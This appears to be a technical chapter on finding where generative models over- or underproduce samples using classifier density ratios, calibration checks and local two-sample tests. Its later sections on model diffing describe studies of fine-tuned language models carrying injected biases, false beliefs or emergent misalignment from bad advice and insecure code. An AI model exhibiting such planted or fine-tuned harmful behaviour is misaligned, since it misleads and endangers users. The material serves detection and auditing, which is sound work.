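The first experiment examined two generators of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. One was a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images and reconstruct them, and the other was a GAN. The autoencoder's overall score was 0.277, close to the maximum of 0.293, and the values of r for its images hardly overlapped with those for real images, so there was little to localize. The GAN scored 0.135, and its values of r covered the same range as those of the real images.

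Xu and colleagues then grouped the real test images by digit. The digits 1 and 6 had the most values above 1, so the team concluded that the GAN underproduces them. The images it overproduced tended to be round and spread out, like many 5s and 8s. The results for 1, 5 and 8 persisted with a different function for limiting the network's output.

High values of r for real 6s could mean that the model draws too few 6s, or that it draws the right number in the wrong handwriting styles. In the second case, real 6s are concentrated in styles the model produces too rarely, so their average r is still above 1. The procedure therefore ends by counting the 6s in both sets, using a digit recognizer for the generated images, to distinguish the two cases.

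For faces, Xu and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". They generated 160,000 images with DDIM, a diffusion model, and 159,719 of them had a lower r than any real photograph. They describe many of these as possible hallucinations and note that the examples they inspected were evenly lit, near-frontal portraits with simple backgrounds. But these images make up 99.8% of the generated set, so their shared features describe the generator's typical output rather than a region where it fails. An artifact present in all the generated images would produce the same result.

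Xu and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts log(2 − r) for the real photographs from the 40 attributes. Since 2 − r = 2/(1 + w), log(2 − r) is close to log 2 − log w when the weight is large. A negative coefficient therefore means that the model underproduces photographs with that attribute, other attributes being equal, because their weights are larger. The most negative coefficient belonged to "5 o'clock shadow" and the most positive to "wearing hat". DDIM apparently produces hats with little difficulty, unlike the invented model in our examples.

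Xu and colleagues interpret "5 o'clock shadow" as strong lighting that casts shadows below the face, but the phrase ordinarily means stubble. The two readings describe different regions and suggest different repairs, so it helps to look at the photographs behind a label before writing a rule. The regression also used the ratio network's training photographs, so memorization may have affected some of the values.

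In the third application, people could not judge the samples by eye. The American Gut Project records which bacteria live in its participants' intestines. After processing, each sample consisted of the relative abundances of 614 species. Xu and colleagues trained a flow-matching model on 10,443 samples and kept 2,611 for testing. The generated samples matched the real ones well on the usual plots of diversity within and between samples, but according to the estimated ratios, most of the generated samples lay in an area outside the range of the real ones.

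To find out which bacteria were responsible, they pooled real and generated samples and computed the rank correlation between r and each bacterial group's abundance. Among the classes, Clostridia had the highest correlation, 0.48, which suggests that the model produces too little of this large class. Opitutae had the most negative, −0.39. Overall, the model tended to produce too much of the groups with few subgroups. These correlations are not independent, because each abundance was measured relative to the geometric mean of all groups in the sample. An excess of many rare bacteria raises that mean and makes Clostridia look scarce even if their absolute share is correct.

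Regressions and correlations over all samples work well for widespread differences like these but poorly for rare ones. If a region holds 0.1% of the pooled samples, and those samples all have a higher r than the others, the rank correlation between r and membership of the region is still only about 0.05. Selecting the samples with the highest r would find the region.

Many collections of images and texts have no attribute labels. Researchers can then look through the selected samples, or group them by their activations in a pre-trained network and describe each group. Grouping texts this way raises additional problems. When Xu and colleagues evaluated the face generators in such a feature space, the differences tended to smooth out and the results depended heavily on the choice of features. It may be better to compute the weights from the raw data and use the features only to group the selected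 samples.

### Other methods that name badly covered samples

Precision and recall for generative models address the same two kinds of failure. Precision is the share of generated samples that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real samples that the model can produce. The usual versions measure resemblance by distance in the feature space of a pre-trained network. "Improved recall" draws a ball around each generated sample, just large enough to reach that sample's k-th nearest generated neighbour, and counts a real sample as covered if it falls in any ball. "Coverage" draws balls around the real samples instead, and counts a real sample as covered if its ball contains a generated one. Both give a list of uncovered real samples as well as a total.

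Such a list contains many false alarms. A real sample is uncovered when its k nearest neighbours in the pooled set are all real. The probability of this is about Cᵏ, where C is the local share of real samples. With k = 4 and a perfect model, it is 1/16. Among 10,000 real portraits, coverage would flag nearly all of the 100 with hats, provided the features place hats together, but also about 620 ordinary ones. With k = 10, it would flag only about ten ordinary portraits by chance, but the larger balls may extend beyond the group with hats. Improved recall can instead miss failures, because a generated sample with no close neighbours gets a very large ball, which can cover real samples that the model never produces.

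Ravuri, Rey and colleagues, in *Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods*, assign a number πᵢ to each real test sample instead. The numbers are non-negative and add up to 1. The method changes them as little as possible from the equal value 1/n, subject to one condition:

Σ πᵢ φ(xᵢ) = average of φ over the generated samples,

where φ(x) stands for the features of x. The reweighted real samples must therefore have the same average features as the model's output. If the model never draws dogs, real photographs of dogs only make this harder, and their πᵢ fall towards zero. The "change" is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the equal values, which allows a πᵢ to reach zero.

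This is closely related to the density ratio. Multiplying the real density by p_gen/p_data gives the model's density, so n·πᵢ corresponds to 1/w. The minimum generally has the form πᵢ ∝ exp(λ·φ(xᵢ)), with one coefficient in λ per feature, so log w is a linear function of the features. The method needs no classifier training, but it relies on features in which a linear rule can roughly separate the missing samples from the others.

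Ravuri and colleagues tested this by removing some of the ten classes from the CIFAR-10 training images and treating the remaining images as the output of a generative model. They compared the class shares implied by each method with the true shares. The table gives the Hellinger distance between the two, so lower is better. The features come from one of two pre-trained networks, Inception or BYOL.

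| Classes removed | Features | Improved recall | Coverage | Empirical likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Inception | 0.307 | 0.158 | 0.143 |
| 2 | BYOL | 0.207 | 0.220 | 0.147 |
| 8 | Inception | 0.640 | 0.481 | 0.367 |
| 8 | BYOL | 0.509 | 0.559 | 0.379 |

Empirical likelihood did best in each case, though its lead over coverage was small when two classes were missing and Inception features were used. When no class was missing, coverage was slightly more accurate.

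The basic method identifies only real samples that the model misses, and it has no solution if no reweighting of the real samples can match the model's average. An extended version assigns weights to both real and generated samples. When Ravuri and colleagues applied it to a diffusion model's images of frilled lizards, it gave zero weight to some real photographs that the model was unlikely to represent and to some generated images that were unlikely to occur among the real ones.

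Two missing classes make up a fifth of CIFAR-10, and smaller regions are harder for the method to find. As with the Fréchet distance, a region's effect on the average features shrinks with its share of the data. A region holding 0.1% of the real data shifts the averages by only a thousandth of its distance from the other samples. With 10,000 samples, the averages vary randomly by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per feature, so the region would have to lie more than ten standard deviations away in some feature to stand out.

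## Checking that a region is real

A flexible classifier gives some samples extreme weights even when the generative model has no fault. Das and colleagues showed this by training a classifier to separate two sets of pion showers from the same simulator. The two sets had no real difference, so the network learned random differences in its training data. Its AUC on held-out showers stayed at 0.5 throughout training, but their weights spread symmetrically around 1, and more widely after 150 epochs than after 10.

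Scoring only held-out samples does not prevent false extremes, because the network also applies the noise it has learned to new showers, raising or lowering their weights at random. If that noise gives log w a standard deviation of 0.5, about 140 of 10,000 faultless samples will have weights above 3. A network tends to give similar inputs similar weights, so these samples may share features even though the tail they form is false.

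### Counting within bins of weight

Weights can be checked by counting. Sort the held-out samples into bins by weight. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, a bin of weights near 5 should contain five real samples for every generated one, because that is what a weight of 5 means. In general,

N_real / N_gen = w

in each bin, once each count has been divided by the size of its set. In the same-source experiment the true ratio is 1 everywhere, so bins with weights of 3 or 0.3 should still hold about as many samples from one set as from the other. Das and colleagues found that the calibration curve exposed the overtrained network, as did its training and validation losses, while the AUC did not.

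Suppose a bin around w = 15 holds 45 real and 3 generated samples. The ratio of real to generated samples is 15, which matches w. If the bin instead held 26 real and 22 generated samples, the ratio would be 1.2, and most of the apparent failure would be noise. The check is weakest in the tails, where it matters most, because bins there hold few generated samples. With only three, the 95% interval for the ratio of 15 extends about a factor of three in each direction.

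A classifier can pass this check and still miss a failure. For example, one that outputs ½ for every sample is perfectly calibrated but finds no failure regions. A bin can also mix samples with very different true weights. If 40 real portraits from a missing region share a bin with 20 ordinary real portraits and 20 ordinary generated ones, the ratio of real to generated is 60/20 = 3. A classifier that gives these portraits a weight of 3 passes the check, although none of them has a true weight of 3. So the real and generated samples that match the rule describing a region need to be counted separately.

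### Reweighting the generated samples

If the weights are right, the generated samples should match the reference data once each sample is counted in proportion to its weight w. A closure test checks this by plotting a feature of the generated samples, with each sample counted w times, and comparing the result with the same plot for real samples. The reweighted plots of the weakest jet in three-jet collisions, described earlier, are an example.

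The average weight over the generated samples should also be 1. If all the weights are too large by the same factor, for example because of a wrong correction for sample sizes, the average will be too large by that factor. But the average is noisy when a few samples have large weights. In the portrait example, one generated portrait in 10,000 has a hat and a weight of 100. A set of 10,000 contains no such portrait 37% of the time, which lowers the average by 0.01 even if the weights are correct.

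Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that the classifier is unreliable if the reweighted generated samples visibly disagree with the real ones in any single feature, but that the weights can be wrong even when every feature agrees. In the earlier example of hats and coats with mismatched colours, a classifier that wrongly gives every portrait a weight of 1 still reproduces the exact shares of black hats and black coats. A stricter test is to train a second classifier to separate the real samples from the reweighted ones.

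A closure test can also fail when the weights are correct. If the model never draws a hat, even perfect weights leave the share of hats at zero, because there are no generated portraits with hats to reweight. The average weight is then 0.99 if hats make up 1% of the real portraits. Before blaming the classifier for a failed closure test, one should check whether the generated set contains any samples where the disagreement occurs.

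### A baseline from real data

Even a faultless model can produce a tail of extreme weights. The expected size of this tail can be estimated by splitting the reference data in two, training the same classifier to distinguish the halves, and counting the extreme weights. If 70 of 10,000 samples exceed a weight of 3 in this run and 80 do so in the comparison with the model, the tail is not evidence of a failure.

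The comparison is fair only if both runs use the same number of training samples, the same settings and the same stopping rule. A network trained on half the data usually overfits more, so a baseline made by splitting the real samples in half can make a genuine tail look ordinary. When real samples are scarce, two sets of generated samples can provide a full-sized baseline, but both will lack any region the model misses.

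A single real-against-real comparison gives one tail, and tails vary between runs. In *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025) repeat the comparison many times to obtain the range of results that chance produces. When reference data is scarce, they suggest resampling it. *The Well-Tempered Likelihood* (2026) notes that the chance distribution of a classifier-based test depends on both the architecture and the sample size and has to be measured, so one project's results can't be reused for others.

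### Testing many points at once

A baseline for the whole tail doesn't tell us which of its samples to believe. Kim, Lee and Lei (2018), in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression*, give a test for individual points. Here m(x) is the classifier's probability C(x), and π₁ is the overall share of real samples. The statistic is

(m(x) − π₁)².

It is zero where the two sources agree. Unlike w, it cannot become infinite. With equal sample sizes its maximum is 0.25, and a portrait with a hat and a weight of 100 comes close at 0.24. The procedure has four steps:

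1. Estimate m from the labelled pool and compute the statistic at each point of interest.
2. Shuffle the labels "real" and "generated" among the samples, estimate m again, and recompute the statistic at the same points.
3. Repeat the shuffle B times. The p-value at a point is (1 + the number of shuffles with a larger statistic there)/(B + 1).
4. Correct the p-values for the number of points.

Shuffled labels contain no information about the samples, so any pattern the classifier finds after shuffling is noise. Because the samples, set sizes and training procedure stay the same, the shuffled runs also show how much this classifier overfits.

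Running 1,000 tests at the 5% level gives about 50 false alarms when nothing is wrong, so a correction is needed. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so each point's p-value must be no higher than 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The smallest p-value that B shuffles can give is 1/(B + 1), so reaching this threshold takes about 20,000 shuffles. The classifier must be retrained for each shuffle, which adds up to about two weeks of computing at one minute per training run.

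Kim and colleagues prove that, for estimates that are weighted averages of nearby labels, large samples make shuffling unnecessary, because the statistic divided by its variance under shuffling follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The theorem does not cover neural networks. The simplest such estimate is the share of real samples among the k nearest neighbours of x. With equal set sizes, its standard deviation under shuffling is about 1/(2√k), or 0.05 for k = 100. At the level of 0.00005, at least 71 of the 100 neighbours must be real. If 40 neighbours come from a missing region and the other 60 are ordinary, we expect only 70 to be real, and the point narrowly fails the test. With k = 40, all the neighbours could come from the region, and the point would then pass easily.

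### What local tests have found

Kim and colleagues applied their test to galaxies seen by the Hubble Space Telescope, each described by seven measurements of its shape. They compared the quarter of galaxies that form stars fastest with the quarter that form them slowest, training a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on 684 galaxies and testing at the positions of another 684. The test located separate regions of the seven-dimensional space where one group was significantly more common than the other. Galaxies in the regions where the slowest group was more common tended to be more compact and less disturbed, as astronomers had found before.

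*Local Two-Sample Testing* (Freeman, Kim and Lee, 2017), an earlier study by the same group, compared heavy with light galaxies and tested at 700 points. It found 108 of the points in regions dominated by heavy galaxies and 169 in regions dominated by light ones. The study used a random forest variant that estimates the variance of its own predictions, and computed p-values from a normal distribution instead of by shuffling labels.

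These examples show that the method works in seven dimensions with about a thousand samples, but they provide little evidence about rare failures, because the 277 flagged galaxies make up 40% of the test set.

Power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists, depends on the regression method. Kim and colleagues prove that the local test reliably detects a difference at x once (m(x) − π₁)² is several times larger than the mean squared error of the estimate of m at x. If we know only that m changes at a limited rate, the smallest squared difference that any test can reliably detect shrinks as n^(−2/(2+D)), where n is the number of samples and D is the number of dimensions. Halving it takes four times as many samples in two dimensions and 23 times as many in seven. For nearest-neighbour and kernel methods, a smaller number can replace D if the data lie near a lower-dimensional surface.

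In their simulations of the whole-set version of the test, with 20 samples from each source, the better method depended on the kind of shift. When one of 400 measurements was shifted by two standard deviations, the random forest detected the difference in 50% of trials and a kernel distance in 36%. When all of 200 measurements were shifted by 0.2 standard deviations, the random forest detected it in 63% and the kernel distance in 94%. Trees can ignore irrelevant measurements, which should help when a failure affects only a few measurements.

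A point can also test as significant when the two distributions agree there. Kim and colleagues state that their error guarantee applies when the distributions are equal everywhere. If they differ somewhere, the guarantee no longer covers the points where they agree. Landa, Qu and colleagues (2021) explain why this is a problem in *Local Two-Sample Testing over Graphs and Point-Clouds by Random-Walk Distributions*. The sample at a given point has only one label, so the evidence must come from its neighbours, and nobody knows exactly which neighbours the regression has used. For example, if the model draws no hats, a smooth estimate of m may be too high for bareheaded people with bulky hair, and the test may flag them.

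Their solution is to test explicit groups of samples. If real samples are significantly overrepresented in a group, one can conclude that the real density exceeds the model's somewhere in that group. The groups must be chosen without looking at the labels, for instance by clustering the pooled samples. A region found through classifier weights meets this condition only on fresh samples, because the labels of the original samples were already used to train the classifier or examine its weights.

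### Finding on one half, counting on the other

The simplest way to confirm a region is to search one half of the data, write down the rule for each candidate region and the direction of the failure, and then count how many samples from the other half fall in each region. This requires no shuffles or second classifier.

Suppose a model generates restaurant reviews, and each half of the data contains 10,000 real and 10,000 generated reviews. A search of the first half finds 20 regions that the model may overproduce. The table shows three invented examples, and each count lists generated reviews first, then real ones.

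| Rule | First half | Second half | One-sided p | p × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a honeymoon | 15 / 0 | 12 / 1 | 0.0017 | 0.034 |
| Ends with a question | 13 / 1 | 9 / 2 | 0.033 | 0.65 |
| Names the waiter | 14 / 0 | 7 / 5 | 0.39 | 1 |

If the sources produced honeymoon reviews equally often, each of the 13 in the second half would be equally likely to be real or generated. Of the 2¹³ = 8,192 possible outcomes, one has no real reviews and 13 have exactly one, so the p-value is 14/8,192 = 0.0017. Multiplying by 20, the number of candidates, gives 0.034, so the region passes at the 5% level. It would not have passed if the search had produced 30 candidates.

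The waiter rule fails because its imbalance nearly disappeared on fresh data. The search had selected the rule for its lopsided count of 14 to 0 in the first half, so the p-value of 0.00006, which assumes the rule was chosen in advance, is not valid. The result for the rule about questions is inconclusive. A count of 9 to 2 would be significant in a single planned test but is unremarkable in one of 20 tests.

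Because the data is split, the correction for multiple tests only has to cover the 20 rules tested on the second half, even if the search examined thousands of combinations of features. The test can also be one-sided, since the first half fixed the direction. A two-sided test would double the honeymoon rule's p-value to 0.068, and the rule would fail. The test relies on rules fixed in advance, so changing "honeymoon" to "honeymoon or anniversary" after seeing the second half requires a third set of data.

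The calculation also assumes independent samples. If eight of the twelve generated reviews answer the same prompt, they are closer to one observation than to eight. If the second half contained ten times as many generated reviews as real ones, each matching review would be real with probability 1/11 under the null hypothesis, instead of 1/2.

Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of accepting even one false region. The Hochberg procedure, which Kim and colleagues used for the galaxies, gives the same protection under some assumptions about how the tests depend on each other, and sometimes accepts more regions. Freeman and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false regions among those accepted. With 20 regions, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/20, and so on, then accepts every region up to the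 last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. If the three smallest p-values were 0.002, 0.004 and 0.006, it would accept all three regions, while Bonferroni would accept only the first. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a developer who will inspect every region anyway, but someone about to announce a single failure needs the stricter protection of Bonferroni or Hochberg.

Even after a region is confirmed, the degree of overproduction can remain uncertain. The counts of 12 generated honeymoon reviews and 1 real one give a weight of 0.08, but the 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.56. This interval implies that the model overproduces these reviews by a factor of at least 1.8, and possibly by several hundred.

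### Why every model fails with enough data

Friedman warned that a test of whether the model differs from the reference at all will nearly always reject once there is enough data, and recent work has quantified this. Running such a test first, and searching for regions only if it rejects, may therefore add little protection.

Cappelli and colleagues use the New Physics Learning Machine, a method developed to find unexpected signals in collider data. It trains a kernel-based classifier, converts the estimated log ratio into a likelihood-ratio statistic, and compares the result with real-against-real runs. In one experiment, the true distribution was a four-dimensional mixture of three Gaussians, and the model was a normalizing flow trained on 500,000 samples. The table shows the median significance in standard deviations. The first results column is for tests of the flow's samples against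 the truth, and the second is for tests of true samples against the flow.

| Samples tested | Truth as reference | Flow as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 1.02 |
| 20,000 | 3.70 | 1.93 |
| 40,000 | 5.93 | 4.05 |

The same flow passes easily with 5,000 test samples and fails clearly with 40,000. A significance therefore means little without the sample size, and two models can be compared only at the same sample size. With 10,000 test samples and the truth as reference, the median significance was 9.88 for a flow trained on 100,000 samples, 4.79 for one trained on 200,000 and 1.93 for one trained on 500,000.

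Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026) argue in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* that this outcome is inevitable. They fitted a normal distribution to samples from a normal distribution, so the model could in principle be perfect, but a likelihood-ratio test still rejected it once the test set was larger than the training set. The evidence against a model grows roughly as the number of test samples times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between truth and model. For a well-specified model with P fitted parameters, that divergence is typically about P/(2·N_train). With two parameters, the product is N_test/N_train, which reaches 1 when the two sets are the same size.

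Badaracco and colleagues propose to test a different hypothesis, that the data agree with the model within the statistical uncertainty of its fit. In the same example, this test did not reject the model even with a million test samples, up to a thousand times the size of the training set. The test needs a reliable uncertainty for every parameter, which they obtain for Gaussian mixtures in a few dimensions. When they tried an ensemble of normalizing flows, the uncertainties were insufficient for large test sets, so the approach is not yet available for large image or text generators.

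Counts within a region have the same property. If hats make up 1% of real portraits but, by chance, 0.85% of the training set, a model that learned its training set faithfully would have a weight of 1.18 there. Enough fresh data would correctly confirm this region as real, even though the difference hardly matters. For each confirmed region, its shares of real and generated data and the interval for the weight are therefore more useful than the p-value.

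### When a check fails or a search finds nothing

If the classifier is poorly calibrated, the sizes of the weights are wrong, but their order may still be useful, and a region found from that order can still be confirmed by a count on fresh data. If the tail of the weights doesn't extend past the real-against-real baseline, the extreme weights are no reason to suspect a failure. Stopping training earlier or averaging several networks may reduce the noise enough to reveal a real failure.

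A region can fail the count test because it is false or because there are too few data. Because counts vary randomly, a region that yields 12 generated samples and 1 real one on average passes only about 58% of the time, with a correction for 20 regions. Doubling both the generated and real sets raises that to about 97%. Collecting new data is therefore worthwhile for the rule about questions, but probably not for the one about waiters.

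A search that finds nothing shows very little unless one knows what it could have found. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a formula exists for the power of a test based on classification accuracy. For n test samples, half of them real on average, and a true accuracy of ½ + δ, the power at the 5% level is about

Φ(2δ√n − 1.64),

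where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A missing region with 1% of the real data allows δ to be at most 0.005. With 20,000 test samples, even the best classifier then detects a difference only 41% of the time. If the region holds 0.1%, the figure is 7%, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms.

Real classifiers do worse, though *Conformal C2ST* (2025) proposes a version of the test that is much more robust to a weak classifier. *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine* (2025) compares tests experimentally by distorting a known distribution by increasing amounts and repeating each test 100 times. It also includes the exact likelihood-ratio test where both densities are known. Badaracco and colleagues, summarizing such comparisons, report that the learned likelihood-ratio test was the most robust overall but required more computation.

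The same idea can be used to measure the power of a search for regions. An evaluator removes a known kind of sample from the generated set, such as all portraits with beards, and runs the whole procedure, including the confirmation. The evaluator then repeats this with smaller groups until the search no longer finds the gaps. If it finds gaps of 0.5% in nine out of ten trials and gaps of 0.1% in one out of ten, finding none in the actual model is fair evidence against gaps of 0.5% that are as easy to recognize as a beard. It is almost no evidence against gaps of 0.1%, or against larger gaps that depend on a subtle combination of features.

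## Telling harmful outputs from merely unusual ones

A region can pass every check in the previous section and still be harmless. The weight w(x) compares how often the reference source and the model produce an output, regardless of whether the output could hurt anyone. A separate judge, which can be a person, rule or model, has to assess whether a given output is harmful. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), for example, mentions a classifier trained to recognize offensive text and a short program that checks for social security numbers.

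Suppose a model answers health questions, and the reference data are answers written by people. The table shows four invented kinds of answer.

| Kind | Example | Reference share | Model share | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and overproduced | recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Harmful, as common as in the reference | recommends antibiotics for a cold | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 |
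| Harmless but overproduced | opens by thanking the user for the question | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Harmless and ordinary | recommends rest and fluids | 20% | 20% | 1 |

A search for low weights finds the dangerous doses, along with a hundred times as many thank-yous. It can't find the advice about antibiotics, because people give that advice as often as the model does. The relative density ratio that Xu and colleagues use can't find it either, because it also equals 1 for that advice.

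Harm can also come from something the model leaves out. Suppose 30% of the real answers about chest pain tell the reader to call an ambulance, but only 3% of the model's answers do. Real answers with this warning have a weight of 0.30/0.03, or 10. The harmful outputs are the generated answers without it, and their weight is 0.70/0.97, or about 0.72, which is too close to 1 to attract attention. A safety review should therefore also read the real samples with large weights and check whether the model omits something that protects people.

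### What the reference decides

Human-written answers contain whatever harmful advice people give, so using them as the reference hides the same advice in the model's output. They also differ from generated text in ways unrelated to content. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019) reports that classifiers trained to separate human from machine text varied greatly in accuracy with text length and the rule for choosing each token. Low weights may therefore reflect the traces discussed earlier rather than harmful content.

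One alternative is to keep only the answers that reviewers approved. If A(x) is the probability that they approve answer x, and Ā is their overall approval rate, the density of approved answers is p_data(x)·A(x)/Ā. This multiplies every weight by A(x)/Ā. If reviewers approve 90% of all answers but only 2% of those recommending antibiotics for a cold, the weight of that advice falls from 1 to about 0.02, so a search for low weights can now find it.

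The reference could also be the model's own answers that reviewers approved. The model's density then cancels, leaving w(x) = A(x)/Ā, where A(x) is the probability that reviewers approve x and Ā is its average over the model's outputs. This removes the traces that distinguish the model's text from another source's, but the classifier becomes a judge trained only on reviewers' decisions. Harmful outputs that reviewers overlook keep a weight near 1.

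A third option is to compare the model with an earlier version. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues that human-written benchmarks can test only for risks someone has already thought of, whereas comparing versions may reveal unexpected ones. But the comparison will not reveal harmful behaviour that both versions share.

The next table gives the weights for each reference. We assume that the dangerous doses first appeared with the latest update, that reviewers approve 2% of them, that the model already thanked users before the update, and that thanking them doesn't affect approval.

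| Model output | Human-written answers | Approved human answers | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| Antibiotics for a cold | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Thanks the user | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

Approved answers are the best of the three options for finding harm, but they take the most work to collect. Using an earlier version of the model takes almost no work and filters out behavior that version already had, which makes it a good choice for checking an update.

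### Exact ratios between language models

When the reference is another language model, we can calculate the weight from the two models' token probabilities, without a classifier. For an answer x to prompt c,

log w(x|c) = Σₜ [log p_ref(xₜ | c, x₍<ₜ₎) − log p_gen(xₜ | c, x₍<ₜ₎)],

where xₜ is the t-th token and x₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before it. Both models read the same text, and we add up the differences. This is simplest when they divide text into tokens in the same way. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use such differences and require a shared tokenizer and the full next-token probabilities of both models. Developers have this access, as do auditors of models with published weights. The probabilities must also include any sampling settings, such as temperature or the removal of unlikely tokens.

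An exact weight has no calibration error, but it can still be hard to interpret. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and the new model is a hundred times more likely than the old one to write the token that makes the dose dangerous. That token lowers log w by 4.6. If the two models' log-probabilities for each of the other 99 tokens differ by about 0.3 in random directions, the differences add up to about 0.3·√99, or 3. So wording alone can change the weight by a factor of 20, enough to hide many dangerous answers among harmless ones.

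Looking at single tokens avoids summing over tokens but still turns up trivial differences. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) searched for the tokens on which two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite disagreed most. They mainly found differences in formatting and minor wording, such as single versus double dollar signs around a formula.

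Another option is to exaggerate the difference between the old and new models and read the resulting text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) adds α times the change in each token's score to the new model's score, so tokens that the update made more likely become even more likely. In our terms, this multiplies each token's probability under the new model by w^(−α), where w is the old probability divided by the new one, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

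In one test, Goodfire, an interpretability company, fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With α = 0.3, it did so once in 30. A language model judged the answers, and it seems to have been strict, because one of the randomly chosen "harmful" answers only suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving. Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect behaviours, not to measure how common they are.

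*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) leaves the sampling unchanged. It runs both models over ordinary web text, lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and counts how often each token makes the list. On models with deliberately injected biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. In another test, the model had learned false facts about cake baking and code comments. When the tokens were grouped automatically, one group was about baking, one was about code, and one was made up almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents. All three were real effects of the training, but the capital letters were a harmless by-product.

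### Describing the differences in words

Someone still has to turn a list of tokens or low-weight outputs into a statement that people can judge. The closest precedent for ranking samples by weight and then describing them is *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022). They trained a classifier to tell which of two sets a text came from and selected the texts it classified most confidently. They then prompted GPT-3 with five texts from each set at a time to generate a total of 60 descriptions of the difference. A second language model checked each description on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each set.

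They tested the system on 54 pairs of text sets whose differences people had already described. For 76% of the pairs, at least one of the best system's top five descriptions meant the same or nearly the same as a human one. A smaller GPT-3, with no special training and no checking step, reached 7%.

The ranking score is the probability that a description fits a random text from one set better than a random text from the other. This is an AUC with the description as the classifier, so it has the weakness described earlier. If a region contains 1% of one set and none of the other, only about four of the 400 pairs would include a text from that region.

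A follow-up by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, judges descriptions of how two sets of data differ by their validity and relevance, much as we separate difference from harm. Validity is the share of one set that fits the description minus the share of the other that does. Relevance is a score from 0 to 2 for how well the description serves the user's goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. The system proposes descriptions from one half of the data, and evaluators check them on the other half. On a collection of 675 real problems, it proposed relevant descriptions 31% more often when given the goal. A safety team could make harm the goal, but a description can be relevant to harm even if none of the outputs are harmful.

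For images, *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) introduced VisDiff. A language model proposes differences between two image sets based on their captions, and CLIP, a network that measures how well a text fits an image, then ranks them. The paper warns that VisDiff can miss meaningful differences and that a person should always interpret the results.

More recent work replaces the proposing model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once and many of which match a recognizable concept. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which of 65,536 features were active in each text, and looked for features that were much more common in one set of texts than in another.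 On two data sets with known differences, the top features scored 0.75 and 0.8 out of 1 for similarity to those differences. The method found larger differences than systems based only on language models and used between an eighth and half as many tokens. The researchers also used it to find that Grok-4 asks about ambiguities more often than nine other models.

The choice of autoencoder matters for safety work. Only 61,521 of the features had descriptions, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire, which supplied the autoencoder, had removed many harmful features. A search using such an autoencoder could miss what a safety team is looking for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point shared just 30% of their features in one large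 case.

Even when the harmful feature is present, it may not be the one that changes most. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) ranked features by how much fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice increased their activity on the fine-tuning data. The two most relevant to the resulting misbehaviour, a "toxic persona" and "sarcastic advice", came 58th and 73rd.

Kempf and colleagues made the first direct comparison of the two approaches, using answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users and testing the descriptions on another 500. One of their models had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The system based on a language model described it as giving unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This description applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts, about 17, but was right in every case. Another description, "shorter answers", applied to 82.6% and was right in 94.2%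 of those cases. Subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the total number of prompts gives a score of 0.73 for the shorter answers and 0.034 for the harmful advice. Ranking by this score would put the harmless change far above the harmful one.

Overall, the two approaches were about equally accurate. The language model described behaviour, while the autoencoder more often pointed to particular words or symbols. Both missed a second model's trained tendency to assume that the user is a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal such an assumption, and on those the fine-tuned model did not make it significantly more often than the original. Because the prompts didn't bring out the behaviour, better descriptions would not have revealed it.

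### Reviewing 1,000 outputs

No published study appears to have used a classifier of real and generated text to discover harmful language-model outputs. The studies above either compare language models with each other or describe differences without looking for harm in particular. The following procedure therefore combines parts that researchers have tested separately:

1. Generate many outputs, compute their weights, and select those with low w.
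2. Group the selected outputs by content, as described earlier for extreme weights.
3. Send a sample from each group to the judge.
4. Send the judge a random sample of all outputs as well, whatever their weights.

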